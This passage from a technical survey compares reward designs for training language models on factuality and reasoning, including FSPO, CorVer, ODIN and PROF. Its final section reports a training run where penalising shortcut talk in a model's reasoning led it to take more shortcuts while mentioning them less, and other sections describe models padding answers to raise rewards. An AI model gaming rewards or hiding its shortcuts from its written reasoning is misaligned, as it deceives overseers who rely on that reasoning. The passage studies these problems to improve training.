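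FactGRPO's reward could encourage padding. Its main term is S / (1 + T), where T is the number of claims in an answer and S is the number of supported ones. An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 therefore scores 0.67, while one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.76, even though 80% of the claims are supported in both. Supported claims count even if they are irrelevant. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of this model's biographies and present this as exploitation of the reward. However, the share ranged from 36% to 46% among the methods that wrote long answers, so FactGRPO's was the lowest. Its biographies also contained slightly fewer claims than those of the untrained model, so this experiment doesn't show that the reward caused padding.

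The automatic claim checker also made mistakes. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. Among the claims on which they agreed, the checker was correct for 97% of those it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, far more than any training method changed it.

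The researchers ran small versions of the methods once each. They trained only a limited set of added weights and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training, so the table doesn't show the best each method can do. Still, the results show that a separate factuality score doesn't guarantee accuracy. The preference or reinforcement stage also changed little, moving accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points. Most of the change came from the earlier supervised fine-tuning, which had already set the format and length of the answers.

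### Taking length out of a reward model

Many developers train a reward model on people's choices between answers and then use its scores in reinforcement learning. If people tend to choose longer answers, the reward model learns to favor length. ODIN, a design from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs. Training makes one output track the answer's length and the other predict people's choices while staying uncorrelated with length. Reinforcement learning uses only the second output, so a model can no longer raise its reward just by writing more.

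Other aspects of style are harder to measure than length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favor the style of particular language models. For each answer, it measured how much more likely the text was under one language model than under others, then compared this with the reward. A model's style accounted for about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and for 4% to 16% in individual cases. When used on synthetic data, a reward model may therefore give high scores to text from a familiar model and so pass on its habits. But the figures are correlations, and they may partly reflect some models having written better answers.

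Removing a score's correlation with length can discard useful information. Suppose that right answers to a set of problems average 300 words and wrong ones 200, because the wrong ones skip a necessary case. A score that is uncorrelated with length will have trouble rewarding answers for including that case. More importantly, neither of ODIN's outputs checks facts. If raters could not tell that a date was wrong, removing their preference for length won't correct the error, so the design makes the general score less dependent on length without adding a signal for correctness.

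### Rewards for single sentences

Reinforcement learning with a single score for the whole answer would make both the right diagnosis and the error about the crystals in the gout example more likely.

Li and Ng's *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* proposes Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), a training method that scores each sentence of a model's response. A verifier compares the sentence with evidence, such as a Wikipedia passage, and gives it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the whole response is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the answer is right. GRPO turns this reward into an advantage, A, which FSPO then adjusts for each sentence.

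| Verdict on the sentence | Response above average (A > 0) | Response below average (A < 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported | More likely | More likely |
| Neither | More likely | Less likely |
| Contradicted | Less likely | Less likely |

In the example, training would make the true sentence about the big toe more likely and the false one about calcium pyrophosphate less likely, even though the diagnosis was right. It would also let the model learn from a question it always gets wrong. If only right answers are rewarded, such a question gives no training signal, so the model can keep repeating a confident wrong answer.

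Li and Ng compared FSPO with two alternatives: GRPO using only the answer reward, and a version that included the sentence scores only in the total reward. FSPO performed better than either throughout training, on mathematics and on HaluEval-QA. Using 4,000 or 8,000 factual examples instead of 2,000 did not further improve results on HaluEval-QA, and using 8,000 lowered accuracy in mathematics.

*Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of one signal against two. Its method, CorVer, uses a small model to pick out the subject and object of each sentence. A program then counts how often the two occur near each other in Wikipedia. The sentence gets −0.2 if they never do, −0.1 for one to four times, 0 for five to nineteen and 0.1 for twenty or more. This is crude because it ignores what the sentence claims about the pair. The false sentence about gout would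 probably score well, since articles on pseudogout mention both gout and calcium pyrophosphate. But when the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 81% of those with a count of at least 20 were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero.

Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the same questions with different rewards, each including a small reward for format. The table shows average accuracy over five tests of short factual questions.

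| Reward | Average accuracy | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 30.3 | – |
| Right answers | 32.6 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia counts | 32.5 | 2.2 |
| Both, with the counts averaged over the response | 35.5 | 5.2 |
| Both, with each count applied to its own sentence | 37.7 | 7.4 |

Combining the two signals gained more than the sum of their separate gains, probably because they make different mistakes. Checking answers against the key misses false sentences that lead to a right answer, while the counts can't be used to tell true sentences about a familiar pair from false ones. The comparison covers one small model, though, and the choice of training questions mattered about as much as how the counts were applied. Without the researchers' selection of questions, the full method averaged 35.1.

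The answers again improved much more than the reasoning. On 1,000 questions that require combining several facts, the share of supported claims in the reasoning rose only from 83.7% to 85.0%. The trained model also made more claims, so the number of unsupported ones stayed at about 0.25 per response. CorVer therefore seems to have added true statements without removing many false ones.

CorVer could hurt accuracy on rare facts, because a quarter of the sentences with a count of zero were true and would still lose points. On PopQA, a test that covers subjects of varying popularity, six models trained with CorVer gained 12.3 points on the most popular quarter of subjects and 7.0 on the least popular quarter. The method helped with obscure subjects too, but it widened the gap between them and popular ones.

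Fan and colleagues also retested FSPO, which raised average accuracy on all four models by 0.7 to 3.7 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, average accuracy reached 33.5, only about one point higher than with the plain reward for correct answers and format. Three other factuality rewards, including KnowRL, lowered average accuracy on at least three of the four models. Those methods were designed for other purposes, such as teaching a model to decline to answer, so low accuracy doesn't quite mean they failed. Still, the choice of factuality signal clearly matters more than having one at all.

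The researchers developed CorVer mainly to reduce cost. Suppose that a model makes 16 attempts at each of three questions in every update, with five sentences per attempt. One hundred updates then need

100 × 3 × 16 × 5 = 24,000

verdicts, and real training runs can be much longer. Training two Qwen models took an average of 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer and about 10 hours with FSPO, whose verifier is a neural network. Cost is thus a weaker objection to sentence-level signals than it was, at least for facts that an encyclopedia covers. Wikipedia counts can't tell anyone whether a step in a proof follows from the one before.

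### Step scores in mathematics

To score each step of a mathematical solution, developers use a process reward model. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods on the same problems. The first rewarded only the final answer. The second added the average step score to that reward, with a weight of 0.8. The third, the paper's own method, called PROF, used the step scores only to select which solutions to train on. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

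| Student | Final answer only | Step scores added | Step scores used as a filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2 | 35.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9 | 47.3 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

Simply adding a second signal made all three students worse. They had learned to write many repetitive steps. For example, a solution with two easy steps that score 0.9 and a doubtful one that scores 0.3 averages 0.70. Adding seven sentences that restate the easy part, each scoring 0.9, raises the average to 0.84 without changing the doubtful step. The students could again earn reward by writing more, even though the signal was supposed to measure reasoning.

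PROF rewards the student only for its final answer. The student writes more solutions than it needs, and PROF separates the correct ones from the wrong ones. It keeps the correct solutions with the highest average step scores. It also keeps some wrong solutions, chosen either at random or for having the lowest step scores, and balances the two groups as far as possible. Correct solutions with only one step or too many are ranked lower, which limits how much the student can gain from repetition.

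The table gives the better of PROF's two versions for each student. The other version scored 39.6, 50.6 and 22.7, so on Llama it did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer alone. With equal compute on the 7B model, PROF still led by almost two points.

The filter itself is less selective than the results might suggest. A Claude model judged that 26.3% of the untrained 7B model's right answers came with flawed reasoning. When PROF discarded the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores, it removed 65.9% of the flawed ones. A random half would have removed 50%. Among the solutions that remained, the flawed share was therefore

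0.263 × 0.341 / 0.5 ≈ 18%.

The student still trained on many bad arguments, though fewer than before. This reduction may be enough to explain the gain, because the filter makes a small improvement in every round, or some of the gain may come from discarding solutions of unusual length.

### Where a checkable answer may be enough

In the same study, most of the drop in flawed reasoning came from rewarding final answers alone. After this training, 8% of the 7B model's right answers had flawed reasoning, compared with 6% for PROF. The figure before training was 26.3%, but it was measured on different problems, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The drop agrees with Wen and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning on final answers can improve mathematical reasoning, and it leaves little for a separate signal for steps to correct.

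PROF's advantage is clearer on a second measure. Ye and colleagues took problems that both trained models had solved, cut off the solutions after each step and had a model finish each one eight times. Continuations from PROF's steps reached the right answer more often on all five tests, by 9% to 37%. This measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true.

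Short factual questions also have checkable answers, but in Fan and colleagues' experiment, training with the answer key alone gained only 2.2 points on them, and adding the second signal more than tripled that gain. The difference probably comes from how much the answer depends on the steps, as the earlier comparison of mathematics with medicine suggested. A biography or a medical explanation often has no single answer to check, so a developer must either judge the claims or go without a signal for truth.

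### Form that does part of the reasoning

Another objection is that nobody can separate the two signals cleanly, because structure is partly form and partly reasoning. When Li, Cao and colleagues trained student models on traces with shuffled steps, the models lost most of the benefit of training on the traces. A developer who rewards "good style" separately has to decide whether a long check counts as style, and a mistake either way does harm.

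The methods above handle style and content differently, often without much discussion. FSPO gives a sentence such as "Wait" a score of 0, so the sentence is rewarded or penalized along with the whole response. CorVer includes a penalty for excess length in its format reward, so long exploration counts as a formatting fault. This probably does little harm on short factual questions, but in competition mathematics it could reduce accuracy, as penalizing words of doubt did for Kim and colleagues' model. Style-Aligned Refinement was meant to separate style from content in the training text instead of the reward, but it also changed some of the content.

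This objection is stronger against a separate reward for style than against a separate test of truth. A program can test whether a solution to the counting problem ends in 33 without classifying the check before that answer as style, structure or content. The correctness-first rule from the two-answer example has the same advantage, because it measures style only when two answers are equally correct.

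### Penalties on written reasoning

A signal aimed at content can still change only the wording. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The training run was small and did not belong to any production model.

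| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61% drop occurred mainly because the model stopped discussing what it did. Say it took 100 shortcuts in some period at the start, 11 of them silently. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, it took 126 in an equal period at the end, about 46 of them silently. Openly mentioned shortcuts would then have fallen by only a tenth, from 89 to 80, while silent ones would have quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model used shortcut-related words roughly as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty very probably caused the drop.

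Other developers have made similar mistakes. According to the post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic reported that a technical error affecting three of its models had exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function.

Rewards for true sentences and sound steps put the same kind of pressure on a trace. A student can lower its error count by learning the facts or by leaving out anything a judge might question, and a judge that scores only the sentences in the trace will not detect what was omitted. Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who follows that policy can still check the claims in the final answer, but cannot use the part of FSPO and CorVer that penalizes false sentences in the trace.
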